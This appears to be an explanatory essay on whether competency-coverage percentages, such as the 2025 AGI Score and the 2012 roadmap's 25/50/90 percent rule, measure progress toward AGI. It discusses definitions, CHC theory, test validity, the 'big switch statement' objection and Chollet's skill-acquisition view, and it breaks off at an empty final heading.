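# Competency percentages as a measure of progress toward AGI

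## What does "halfway to AGI" mean?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model GPT-5 a score of 57 percent and GPT-4, a model from 2023, a score of 27 percent. On its scale, 100 percent stands for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in its loosest sense means an AI system with roughly the breadth of ability that humans have.

The 57 percent "AGI Score" is a share of the points on a list of ten broad mental abilities, among them mathematics, working memory and hearing, with ten points for each. The idea of counting abilities is older. In 2012 twelve researchers suggested that covering 25, 50 or 90 percent of a list of human competencies could mark stages of progress. But a score of 57 percent doesn't by itself mean that AI had come a little more than halfway to AGI by 2025, and most of the confusion about these percentages comes from treating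 a share of the list as a share of the distance to AGI.

### What people mean by AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Shane Legg, reports that Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 and that Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell links the term's spread to frustration with projects such as Deep Blue, the system that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Some researchers thought their colleagues had settled for machines that mastered one task, and they wanted a name for the original, broader goal.

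The definitions agree on "broad, like a human" but differ in what they count as the achievement. Hendrycks and colleagues count cognitive breadth, so an AGI must match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They exclude physical skill. They also exclude economic value, since an iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. OpenAI's Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, counts economic output and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet rejected skill as a measure, because a developer with unlimited training data can produce a system that is very skilled at many tasks but still generalises badly. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns its experience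 and built-in knowledge into new skills. ARC Prize, which runs a series of tests based on Chollet's idea, regards the economic definition as a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compared three well-known proposals, including those of Hendrycks and Chollet, and concluded that they measure different quantities rather than estimate the same one. This seems right, and it means that percentages from different proposals cannot be converted into one another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7 percent under standard conditions on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's test of how systems cope with unfamiliar interactive environments. That does not put Astra 5.7 points ahead of GPT-5, whose 57 percent measures something different.

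A verdict on AGI also means little until the speaker has picked a definition. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared after Astra's release that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He specified no definition, test or threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which also found that no generally accepted test exists. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

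### A small invented example

Suppose a firm builds an office assistant called Clerk and decides that a fully general office assistant needs four competencies, or kinds of ability, such as reading or planning. Nobody can observe a competency directly, so the firm writes a task for each one, which is a concrete piece of work with a rule for marking it. The firm counts a competency as covered if Clerk reaches the cut-off of 80 correct answers out of 100.

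| Competency | Task | Correct out of 100 | Reaches the cut-off of 80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Answer questions about letters | 96 | Yes |
| Arithmetic | Check invoices | 84 | Yes |
| Planning | Fit meetings into a week | 60 | No |
| Memory | Recall instructions from earlier days | 0 | No |

The four separate results are Clerk's profile. To get a single number the firm needs a rule of aggregation, which turns a profile into one figure. One such rule is to count the competencies that reach the cut-off and divide by the length of the list. The result is a coverage score, and Clerk's is two out of four, or 50 percent. (A coverage score can also give some competencies more weight than others; here all four count the same.)

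### Four readings of "50 percent"

The firm's 50 percent figure determines only one of the four readings, the coverage score. This is the share of the firm's list that Clerk has covered, and it depends on which list and cut-off the firm chose.

A listener might instead take the figure for an average level of performance. Clerk's average is (96 + 84 + 60 + 0) / 4, or 60 percent, which can't be worked out from the coverage score alone. A system with results of 80, 80, 0 and 0 and one with 100, 100, 79 and 79 also cover half the list, but their averages are 40 and 89.5. Coverage mostly measures breadth, while the average also reflects level, and breadth and level can vary independently. Musser illustrates this with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

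"Halfway" could also refer to the share of the research effort completed, which is *E* / (*E* + *R*), where *E* is the effort already spent and *R* is the effort still needed. The firm knows *E*; suppose it is ten engineer-years. If Clerk's memory needs only a database and its planning needs only some extra training, *R* might be two engineer-years, and the firm has done 83 percent of the work. If memory for earlier days needs a design nobody has invented yet, *R* might be 90, and the firm has done 10 percent. Clerk's test results are the same in both cases, so the firm can't work out *R* from them. A zero on the memory task shows that the ability is missing, but not how hard it would be to add.

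The share of time elapsed can also differ from the share of effort completed, because the pace of work can change. Suppose a firm's two engineers spent five years on the first ten engineer-years of work, bringing its coverage score to 50 percent, and 20 engineer-years remain. The firm has completed a third of the effort. If it now expands to 20 engineers, the rest will take one year, so five-sixths of the total time has passed. If it instead cuts its staff to one engineer, the rest will take 20 years, so only a fifth of the time has passed.

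The AGI Score lies between the first two readings. Like a coverage score, it uses a fixed list, but *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes it as an arithmetic mean of results in the ten domains, and a system can earn partial credit in a domain. GPT-5 got seven points out of ten for reasoning about new problems and none for storing new long-term memories. The score contains no term for effort or time. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "the substantial gap remaining before AGI", which readers can easily take to mean a distance. But when they forecast that a score of 100 percent was unlikely within the next year, they argue from particular unsolved problems, such as hallucination (stating false things as fact) and continual learning, rather than from the 43 missing points.

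### Where lists of human abilities come from

The firm chose Clerk's four competencies arbitrarily. Psychologists have a more disciplined method, which starts from how people's test results correlate.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern early in the twentieth century and proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explains it. Statistically, *g* summarizes the positive correlations among the tests. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test, and the rest comes from more specific abilities, practice, and luck on the day. No one knows what causes *g*, and some researchers deny that general intelligence exists, as the psychologist Alison Gopnik does in the *Scientific American* article.

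Researchers use factor analysis to find the more specific abilities. If people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, reading comprehension, rotating shapes in the mind, copying patterns with blocks, and tracing mazes, the scores on every pair of tests will probably correlate positively. But the three verbal tests will tend to correlate more strongly with one another than with the three spatial tests, and the spatial tests will cluster in the same way. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would reproduce this pattern. In this example they would probably find two, which they might name "verbal ability" and "spatial ability" after seeing which tests go with each. These names are the researchers' interpretation, since the calculation only groups the tests. Because the two factors also correlate with each other, researchers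 can repeat the procedure on the factors and arrive at something like *g*.

The best-known product of this work is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. It is named after Raymond Cattell, who distinguished accumulated knowledge from the ability to solve new problems; John Horn, who extended Cattell's scheme; and John Carroll, who published a large survey of factor-analytic studies in 1993. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and each broad ability into narrow ones, such as quickly scanning a complicated picture. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence and derive their ten domains from it. Some psychologists dispute parts of it.

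Factor analysis works on differences between people. If everyone could recall yesterday equally well, recall of yesterday would never appear as a factor, however much people depend on it. "General" also means something different in *g* than it does in AGI. *g* is a dimension on which people who can all do a great many things differ, while AGI is about being able to do a great many things at all. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds it surprising that AI researchers have argued over general intelligence largely without consulting the psychologists who already had a definition of it.

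Psychologists don't measure intelligence in percentages. An IQ score compares a person with other people, and the scale is set so that 100 is the average rather than a maximum. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from CHC theory, but they had to add the endpoint at which a system scores 100 percent.

### Whether the test measures the ability, and whether the score predicts anything

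Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Suppose the weekly timetables in Clerk's planning task came from a textbook that was also in Clerk's training data. Clerk could reproduce some of the printed answers, and its score of 60 would partly reflect memorization. Burnell and colleagues name both of the usual causes of low validity: tasks that fail to isolate the ability in question, and contamination, where a system has already been exposed to the test material. Either can make a competency look covered when it is not.

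Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts performance outside the test. Psychologists estimate it for people by correlating their test scores with an outcome such as college grades or job performance ratings. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the outcome that the scores account for, so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to 9 percent.

A test can have one kind of validity without the other. Clerk's invoice task may measure arithmetic perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether the firm could hand over its bookkeeping, because bookkeeping also requires remembering last month's queries. Mitchell makes a related complaint about giving AI systems the bar exam and other tests designed for humans: a machine that matches a human's score cannot necessarily do what that human can. This is partly because human abilities are correlated. A person who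 passes the bar exam can almost certainly remember a client from one day to the next, even though the exam does not test this. A machine that passes may not be able to, so evaluators have to test its memory separately.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their AGI Score does not directly predict automation or AI's spread through the economy. To show that it predicts any outside result, researchers would need scores for many systems and records of how each performed in use. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores for only two systems, GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is too few to estimate a correlation.

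## What did the 2012 roadmap propose?

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) proposed the marks of 25, 50 and 90 percent in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, an article in *AI Magazine*. The percentages take up one paragraph near the end. Most of the article covers the list of abilities that the percentages refer to and the settings in which researchers could test an AI system for those abilities.

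### The Knoxville workshop and its goal

The article grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in October 2009. A participant described the workshop the following week in *AGI Roadmap meeting*, written for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technologies. According to that account, Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel, two of the article's twelve authors, organized the workshop. The group wanted milestones and metrics for judging progress. The main problem, the participant wrote, was that "we don't really know how intelligence works", so nobody could tell which pieces of it were essential.

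A technology roadmap usually shows one line of milestones from a known starting point to an agreed result. The group had neither, because AI projects began from very different assumptions and researchers disagreed about what would count as success. So it decided to map the territory first and then place milestones on it, without prescribing a route between them.

Adams and colleagues took the roadmap's final goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI. Nilsson had written in 2005 that human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people are paid to do. He wanted engineers to build general-purpose systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs humans can learn, rather than a separate machine for each job.

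The authors settled for this broad goal because they thought the variety within human intelligence made a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI "practically impossible". They give this reason in a single sentence, but their review of psychology helps explain it. One person can be much better in some domains than in others, and two people with similar overall results can have different strengths. To rank everyone on one fine-grained scale, a psychologist would have to decide how to weigh verbal skill against spatial skill, and human intelligence doesn't seem to provide fixed weights. The authors did encourage precise metrics for specific capabilities.

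Nilsson had in fact proposed a percentage of his own, which Adams and colleagues don't mention. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the passage: progress could be measured by the "fraction of these jobs" that machines can acceptably perform. His sample of jobs included paralegal, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counselor. He later refined the test so that it asked whether machines could do the jobs, whether or not anyone had actually automated them, as MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) recounts. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.)

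Adams and colleagues kept Nilsson's goal but counted competencies instead of jobs, so their percentage and goal are in different units. They offer no evidence that a system with half of the competencies could do half of the jobs, or any particular share of them.

### Fourteen competency areas

The authors' list has 14 broad areas, each with between four and seven subareas, for a total of 73.

| Competency area | Some of its subareas |
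|---|---|
| Perception | Vision, smell, touch |
| Memory | Working, episodic (for events), procedural (for skills) |
| Attention | Visual, auditory, social |
| Social interaction | Cooperation, competition, relationships |
| Planning | Tactical, strategic, social |
| Motivation | Subgoal creation, deferred gratification, altruism |
| Actuation | Tool use, navigation, physical skills |
| Reasoning | Deduction, induction, causal reasoning |
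| Communication | Verbal, gestural, musical |
| Learning | Imitation, reinforcement, experimentation |
| Emotion | Expressing, perceiving and controlling emotions |
| Modeling self and other | Self-awareness, theory of mind (a grasp of what others believe) |
| Building and creation | Construction with objects, formation of new concepts |
| Quantitative ability | Counting, arithmetic with small numbers |

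The workshop participants chose these areas by what Adams and colleagues call "an intuitive approach", rather than deriving them from correlations among test results, as psychologists did with the abilities in CHC theory. Adams and colleagues say that cognitive science could not yet supply anything close to a complete list. The resulting list has some overlaps. Sympathy and empathy each appear twice, once under emotion and once under modeling self and other, and communication is both an area and a subarea of social interaction. Quantitative ability goes no further than small-number arithmetic and measuring with simple tools, whereas mathematics makes up a tenth of the AGI Score.

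This untidiness matters more when somebody uses the list as the denominator of a percentage than when they use it for its original purpose, which was to help people write tests. The roadmap warns that a team might choose a testing environment and then, without noticing, write only the tasks that suit it. A team with a text-based program, for example, might never test whether the program could find its way around a room. With a broad list, the team would at least notice the omission. The roadmap advocates this way of generating tasks, not any particular list.

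The roadmap also deliberately leaves the areas unordered, even though children acquire some of these abilities before others. Researchers in developmental robotics tended to start with perception and movement and leave language for later, while researchers who built systems on formal logic often did the reverse. Any fixed order would have favored one group. This is presumably why the percentage rule depends only on how many areas a system covers.

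### Scenarios, from video games to coffee

To turn their list of abilities into a test, Adams and colleagues proposed scenarios. They defined a scenario as a set of tasks in a specified environment, together with assumptions about how the system interacts with that environment. They thought tasks made little sense without a setting. For instance, engineers who had built self-driving cars for a desert course had to rethink their approach significantly when the next competition moved to city streets.

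The 2012 roadmap adapted two lists from Laird and Wray's *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (2010) to decide which settings were demanding enough. One list has eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents. For example, the environment should be complex and changing, other agents should affect the outcome, and tasks can be new to the system. The other has twelve requirements for a system's architecture, or underlying design, such as the ability to keep learning as experience comes in. Laird and Wray hypothesized that their requirements were necessary for human-level intelligence but assumed they were not yet sufficient.

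Adams and colleagues added a requirement that the environment be open, so that a system can't rely on a fixed library of objects and events. They also relaxed Laird and Wray's requirement that a system have one fixed structure for all tasks. They allowed the structure to change, provided that the system makes the changes itself, without a programmer stepping in to help with a new task.

The article announces seven scenarios but describes only six under their own headings. The seventh may be Nilsson's employment goal, which the authors place at the far corner of their map. The six are:

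- **General video-game learning.** The system learns a wide range of games, including some that its developers have never seen. It gets only the picture, sound and controls that a human player gets, and it has to work out the rules by playing. Testers record its scores and how long it takes to learn.
- **Preschool learning.** A robot, or a character in a virtual world, plays with blocks and balls and talks with people. Testers adapt the tasks that psychologists use with young children.
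- **Reading comprehension.** The system works through the grade-school reading curriculum and takes the same assessments as the pupils. It starts with picture books, so it has to connect the text with the pictures.
- **Story or scene comprehension.** The system watches a film or cartoon and retells it in words, or reads a story and retells it in another form, such as a sequence of film.
- **School learning.** The system joins a real high school class as a virtual student. It must make academic progress at the pace of a human student and also handle the social side of the classroom.
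- **The Wozniak test.** A robot makes coffee in a stranger's house.

The roadmap places these on a map with two axes. One follows Jean Piaget's stages of child development, from the infant's sensing and moving to the adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn with help from other people and their culture's tools. Video games cover a large area of the map because they range from *Pong* to *Half-Life*.

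The Wozniak test is named after Steve Wozniak of Apple, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot must knock, explain itself to the householder, find the kitchen and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. Most ten-year-olds could do this with a little practice. According to the roadmap, the hard part for a robot would be coordinating vision, speech, planning and movement when nobody had defined the separate problems in advance.

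The participant who wrote the Foresight Institute account says that he proposed the coffee test scenario, and he called it a *pons asinorum*, an early hurdle that trips up weak students. The published article instead describes it as the equivalent of the Turing test for AI systems with bodies. MIRI went further and listed it among possible working definitions of AGI. In the roadmap, it is only one milestone and a special case of Nilsson's employment test.

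### Tasks and metrics

The next step was to write tasks, each of which would address one or more competency areas within a scenario. Adams and colleagues give ten examples, of which these are three:

| Scenario | Competency area | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual preschool | Modeling self and other | Ben puts a ball in the red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves and Ben moves the ball to the blue box. Where does Sam think the ball is? |
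| Robot preschool | Memory | Answer simple questions about the times when the robot received an unusually large or small reward |
| Wozniak test | Reasoning | Cope with incomplete equipment, such as a drip pot that has lost its top |

Every task also needs a metric, which should be a number wherever possible. The memory task comes closest to having one. The robot should answer questions about the notable events significantly more accurately than questions about events at random times. If it got 70 percent of the questions about notable events right and 50 percent of the others, a tester could check whether chance might explain the difference. But the roadmap sets no level at which the robot would count as having a good memory, and none of the ten examples has a pass mark.

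The ball task is now open to contamination because psychologists have published many versions of this story, and a large text training set probably includes at least one of them.

Adams and colleagues also require the tasks for each scenario to cover all the competency areas between them. With 14 areas and six scenarios, there are 84 combinations of an area and a scenario. The ten example tasks cover nine of these combinations and only seven of the areas, leaving out perception, attention, planning, motivation, emotion, building and quantitative ability. A single task can address several areas, so a complete test wouldn't need 84 tasks. Adams and colleagues suggest a few dozen, most of which had yet to be written.

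Some of the scenarios also seem unable to meet the condition. The virtual high school student doesn't have to see, recognize speech or move a body, because the testers give it a symbolic description of the classroom, prepared by hidden staff if necessary. The reading scenario doesn't require a body at all. The roadmap sensibly allows such shortcuts so that researchers can study reasoning or social skills without waiting for better robots. But if hidden staff do the seeing and hearing, a good result isn't evidence of the system's perception. A tester would have to leave those areas out of the scenario or add tasks from elsewhere.

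### The 25, 50 and 90 percent rule

The rule is given as an example. If an AGI system performs well in several of the scenarios, on diverse metrics from tasks assessing 50 percent of the competency areas, its creators "would seem justified" in claiming very substantial progress toward AGI. At 90 percent they would seem justified in claiming to be almost there, and at 25 percent they could reasonably claim interesting progress. The 2011 preprint of the article puts "almost there" and "interesting AGI progress" in quotation marks, which suggests that these phrases weren't intended as technical terms.

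A quarter of the 14 areas is 3.5 and 90 percent is 12.6, so a developer who counts whole areas has to round up.

| Stated share | Areas needed | Actual share | Ways to choose the areas | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 4 | 29 percent | 1,001 | Interesting progress |
| 50 percent | 7 | 50 percent | 3,432 | Very substantial progress |
| 90 percent | 13 | 93 percent | 14 | Almost there |

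Twelve areas make 86 percent, which falls short. So "90 percent" means that the system lacks at most one area.

There are 14! / (7! × 7!), or 3,432, ways to reach 50 percent, and some have no areas in common. For example, a program might do well in memory, reasoning, planning, communication, learning, quantitative ability and building, while a companion robot does well in the other seven areas: perception, attention, actuation, motivation, emotion, social interaction and modeling self and other. Under the rule, the teams that built them could both claim very substantial progress, but someone who heard only "50 percent" would not know which kind of system either team had built.

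The companion robot and the program cover the whole list between them, but it may not be possible to add the two together. Adams and colleagues quote a warning from Laird and Wray that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may not be extendable to the others while still meeting the original ones. The robot's design might have no room for the program's reasoning, in which case its team would have to start again to get past 50 percent. Adams and colleagues say that individual research projects are better placed to take up this challenge, and they don't return to it when they introduce the percentages.

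At 90 percent there are far fewer combinations of areas, but it still matters which area is missing. A system that lacks only emotion and a system that lacks only learning would both count as close to AGI. Nilsson's goal was a machine that people could teach to do new jobs, and the system without learning would not meet that goal.

Adams and colleagues call the rule a "qualitative assessment of progress". They deny that the roadmap gives a highly rigorous or objective way of assessing the percentage of progress toward AGI, and they see no obvious way to derive a precise measure from their competencies and scenarios. They also say that their list is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence. They defend the rule on the grounds that it gives researchers a better sense of progress than they would have without a roadmap.

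The defense is fairly convincing against the kind of evidence that was making headlines at the time. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in early 2011, and Deep Blue had earlier won at chess, but engineers would have had to reprogram either one substantially before it could do anything else. Neither could have attempted several of the scenarios, so neither would have earned even the claim of interesting progress. A rule that withholds credit from impressive but narrow systems gives researchers useful information.

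The roadmap is less convincing on the particular numbers. It doesn't explain why the marks fall at 25, 50 and 90, and it reports no trial in which different people scored the same system, so it's hard to know whether two careful observers would arrive at similar percentages.

### What a scorer would have to decide

Adams and colleagues left open some decisions that anyone using the rule would have to make. The most obvious is the cut-off for "performed well", which could mean matching an average adult, matching a five-year-old, or beating the best existing system. A system's percentage could change a great deal depending on the cut-off.

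The scorer would also have to decide how much of an area a system must cover. Memory has five subareas, including memory for facts and memory for events. If a system recalls facts very well but cannot recall events, the scorer could give it full, partial, or no credit for memory.

"Several" scenarios is vague too. It might mean three out of six, and the robot preschool and the virtual preschool might count as one scenario or two. It's also unclear whether a system has to cover the same areas in each scenario. Suppose it does well on five areas in video games and five in preschool, with three areas in common. That makes seven areas in at least one scenario, or 50 percent, but only three in both, or 21 percent. The 50 percent figure would count as very substantial progress, while 21 percent is below the lowest mark.

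The rule appears to weight the 14 areas equally, but the roadmap never says they are equally important. Counting the 73 subareas instead would give perception, which has seven, almost twice the weight of planning, which has four.

The rule also permits a system made up of many specialized programs and a switch that selects the right one for each task. The roadmap acknowledges this risk but argues that many of the areas involve learning and generalization, so the specialized programs would themselves have to be able to learn a good deal.

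### Has anyone applied the rule?

No one appears to have published a case of using the rule to score an AI system. Researchers did notice Adams and colleagues' article, which has 150 citations according to its University at Buffalo entry.

The most likely explanation is that the authors never completed the test that the rule depends on. At the end of the article, they said they still had to describe the scenarios in more detail, refine the list of competency areas, and then create the tasks and metrics, and they invited other researchers to join in. Until someone did this work, there was no test on which a system could score 50 percent.

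The authors proposed a roadmap instead of a contest because, they said, contest organizers would have to decide which tasks came first and would put off researchers who worked in a different order. This kept the roadmap open to many approaches. It also left no one responsible for setting a cut-off, running the tests and publishing the results.

There may also have been few systems worth scoring. *From here to AGI*, a later roadmap by Goertzel and Yu, described the complex architectures designed with AGI in mind as "partially implemented and inadequately tested". A developer with a half-built system had little to gain from testing it on several dozen tasks in several environments.

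Hendrycks and colleagues published percentages for real systems in 2025, but they used a different list of competencies than the 2012 roadmap and didn't share its requirement of good performance in several scenarios. GPT-5's AGI Score of 57 percent is above the roadmap's mark for "very substantial progress", but someone would have to test GPT-5 on the roadmap's list to make that claim under the 2012 rule.

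## Is the competency list necessary or sufficient for general intelligence?

Adams and colleagues concede that their competency list is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence, and they say the same of the criteria they took from Laird and Wray. The 2012 percentages count items on the list, so any fault in the list also affects the percentages.

A competency list is necessary for general intelligence if every generally intelligent system has all the competencies on it, and sufficient if every system that has them all is generally intelligent. Percentages based on the list can be too low if it isn't necessary, because a generally intelligent system might lack one of the competencies and score below 100 percent. They can also be too high if the list isn't sufficient, because a system might score 100 percent without being generally intelligent.

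It's hard to make a competency list both necessary and sufficient. Adding an item makes the list more likely to be sufficient but less likely to be necessary, because the list is necessary only if every item on it is. If each of the 73 subareas on the 2012 list had a 99 percent chance of being necessary, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were necessary would be 0.99^73, or about 48 percent.

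Laird and Wray's hypothesis that their 12 requirements are necessary is easier to defend because their list is short and abstract. One requirement is that a system can hold beliefs that don't depend on what it currently perceives. A general intelligence without that ability is much harder to imagine than one that can't taste.

### Which abilities could a general intelligence lack?

Many people have no sense of smell, and they are no less intelligent than other people. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, but she graduated from college and wrote several books. A scorer who counts whole areas might not penalize someone who lacks only smell, since that person still has six of the seven perceptual subareas. But the 2025 AGI Score treats hearing as a separate domain, so a deaf person could earn at most 90 of its 100 points. A general intelligence does seem to need some way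 of taking in information, whether through a sense or as text.

Whether memory is necessary depends on what "general intelligence" means. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, yet he scored above average on IQ tests. A psychologist relying on those tests would call him intelligent. But Nilsson wanted a system that could learn any of thousands of jobs, and Molaison could not have learned most of them.

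A machine might also get the same results as a person by different means. Chollet gives an example from chess in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. In 1973 Allen Newell listed the abilities that people use to play, including planning, perception, memory and several kinds of learning. Researchers expected that a program would need these abilities to play well. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 without most of them, mainly by searching through possible moves. So a task doesn't necessarily require the abilities that people use for it.

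Some of the 2012 items look doubtful for this reason. People need deferred gratification, for example, which the list places under motivation, because immediate rewards tempt them, but a machine that felt no temptation could carry out a ten-year plan without it. Imitation is one of the list's five ways of learning, but a system that learned well from experiments and books might not need it.

Adams and colleagues thought that a full AGI must have certain competencies, such as the ability to create new concepts when a situation calls for them. They would hesitate to call a system without this ability human-level, even if it answered questions about familiar things far more intelligently than Watson. Their example is convincing because other abilities can't easily compensate for an inability to create concepts. A person who can't smell smoke can install an alarm, but a medical system that couldn't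 form the concept of infection might record every symptom on every ward and never work out why handwashing saved lives.

The items that remain are mostly broad: some source of information, some memory, some way of learning, and the ability to form new concepts. A coverage score gives them no extra weight. Forming new concepts is one of four subareas of building and creation, alongside physical construction, verbal invention and social organization. If a scorer credits an area whenever a system does well in three-quarters of its subareas, a system that never forms a new concept could still get credit for all 14 areas and score 100 percent.

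### The big switch statement

In programming, a switch statement checks a value and runs the block of code that matches it. Adams and colleagues use the term "big switch statement" for a bundle of narrow programs with a simple mechanism for choosing among them. A bundle for the robot preschool might include separate programs for stacking blocks, answering questions about who saw the ball move, and counting. The robot would pass all three tasks, but if a teacher asked it to sort the dress-up clothes, it would have no program to run.

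This is a serious objection to sufficiency because the preschool robot can do only what its developers thought of in advance. Being made of separate programs wouldn't by itself disqualify the robot. Adams and colleagues don't rule out that the human mind is itself a big switch statement, and Chollet describes a long tradition of similar views, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a large collection of fairly fixed programs. (Chollet thinks this picture is probably wrong, as is the opposite view that the mind starts as a blank slate.) If human minds turned out to be collections of separate programs, nobody would conclude that people lack general intelligence.

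A system could also fail because of abilities that the list leaves out. One omission matters a good deal. The coffee test depends on coordinating several abilities, but the list has no item for coordination beyond combining the senses and combining forms of communication. A developer could test vision, speech, planning and movement separately, find that the robot passes, and still have a robot that can't make coffee. (Goertzel's idea of cognitive synergy, that the components of a general intelligence depend on one another, makes this more worrying.)

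Laird and Wray's warning about architectures that can't be extended raises a different problem with partial scores. Even if having every competency on the list were sufficient for general intelligence, having half of them would not necessarily mean progress toward it. A team that reached 50 percent by writing separate programs could write more, but it would be no closer to a system that doesn't need them.

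### Does the list's emphasis on learning rule out the switch?

Adams and colleagues reply that a bundle of programs could not cover the areas involving learning unless its programs could learn. This argument is reasonable for a system that covers the whole list, but much weaker for one with a partial score.

Only about eight of the 73 subareas are plainly about learning or generalization: the five kinds of learning, language acquisition, induction, and forming new concepts. These fall in four areas (learning, communication, reasoning, and building and creation). A developer could skip all four and still cover ten of the 14 areas, or 71 percent. Those ten include memory, which involves storing new facts, but an ordinary database can do that. Under the 2012 rule, a bundle of programs with no real ability to learn could support a claim of "very substantial progress."

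The example tasks for learning also have weaknesses. In one, a character in the virtual preschool learns to build a structure, such as a pyramid of blocks. It should learn faster from imitation, rewards and spoken instructions together than from imitation and rewards alone. Suppose one system needs 40 attempts without instructions and 20 with them, while another needs only two attempts either way. The slower system passes and the faster one fails. The task can show whether a system benefits from instructions, but it's a poor test of how well the system learns.

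In another task, the virtual high school student starts with basic concepts, such as numbers and variables, and learns to solve a textbook's problems using the techniques the book explains. That was a sensible test in 2012, but contamination makes it harder to run on a language model, which may have already learned most of the material in training.

The roadmap has a better defense in its advice on designing tests. Adams and colleagues prefer fairly broad families of tasks to highly specific ones, and want them set in a wide class of environments, such as any preschool rather than a particular one the developers know about. This makes a switch much more expensive to build. If a kitchen task can vary in ten ways, with ten possibilities for each, it has ten billion versions, and nobody can write a separate program for each. Adams and colleagues make this argument about coffee, saying that a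 developer could store a database of every coffee machine on the market, but that programming the exact movements for every machine in every kitchen would be prohibitively expensive. They conclude that the only economical approach is to build a robot that can learn.

The strength of this argument depends on what counts as economical. Chollet describes a simple program that stores a huge table of situations, each paired with a good action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar one in the table and takes the action listed there. With enough data, he argues, this program could master any task for which developers can generate unlimited examples, such as any video game. Its ability to generalize would never improve, because adding rows to the table doesn't change how the program judges similarity. Developers can therefore get a lot of performance by adding data, without writing ten billion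 programs.

OpenAI Five, for example, beat top human players of the video game *Dota 2* after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet claimed in 2019 that deep learning systems in general resemble his lookup table, though he allowed that later methods might generalize better. Whether or not that claim still holds, you can't tell from a high score alone how a system got it.

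### Skill and the ability to acquire skills

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill because skill is evidence of learning ability in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so when a person plays it well, we can infer that they are good at learning and could probably have learned many other things. We can't infer the same about a chess program. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution into a program, the program's correct answer reflects the engineer's intelligence.

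Chollet's alternative, the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, takes account of four things:

- the scope, or range of tasks, over which somebody is judging the system
- how hard it is to generalize from what the system has already met to the new tasks
- the system's priors, meaning the knowledge its developers built in
- its experience, meaning the data or practice it has had

In simplified form, the measure divides the difficulty a system overcomes by the sum of its priors and experience. Suppose two systems reach the same level on equally difficult tasks, but one used 10 units of priors and experience and the other used 1,000. The first is 100 times as intelligent by this measure, though both get the same score on a competency list.

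This view is older than Chollet's paper. Minsky had defined AI in 1968 by the tasks that machines could do, whereas John McCarthy, another founder of the field, stressed tasks for which nobody had prepared the machine. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything." Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says that AGI is about being able to figure out how to do things you don't yet know how to do, not about knowing how to do lots of things. He gives the example of running a restaurant. Developers could train an AI system on files and emails from many successful restaurants, or build a restaurant simulator for it to practice in. A human owner instead opens the restaurant and learns as she goes.

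The 2012 roadmap is closer to this view than its percentages suggest. Learning is central to Nilsson's goal, which Adams and colleagues adopted, but it's only one of the 14 areas the percentages cover.

There are good objections to treating learning as the whole of intelligence. A system that learned quickly but hadn't yet learned anything would be of no use to an employer, who might sensibly prefer a slow learner that already knew the job. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want the task done. The learning view also needs a cut-off for how good a system must be at figuring things out, just as a competency list does. Byrnes's example of something that current AI systems can't do is to found a company without human help and bring its revenue to a billion dollars a year. Critics have pointed out that almost no human could do that either, and Byrnes replied that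 he meant it as an example, not a definition.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue commenting on Chollet, one speaker doubts that everything we mean by intelligence comes down to acquiring skills efficiently, but accepts that doing so is one manifestation of intelligence. This seems right, and it implies that a good assessment should include learning, though not necessarily learning alone.

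### Can learning be an item on the list?

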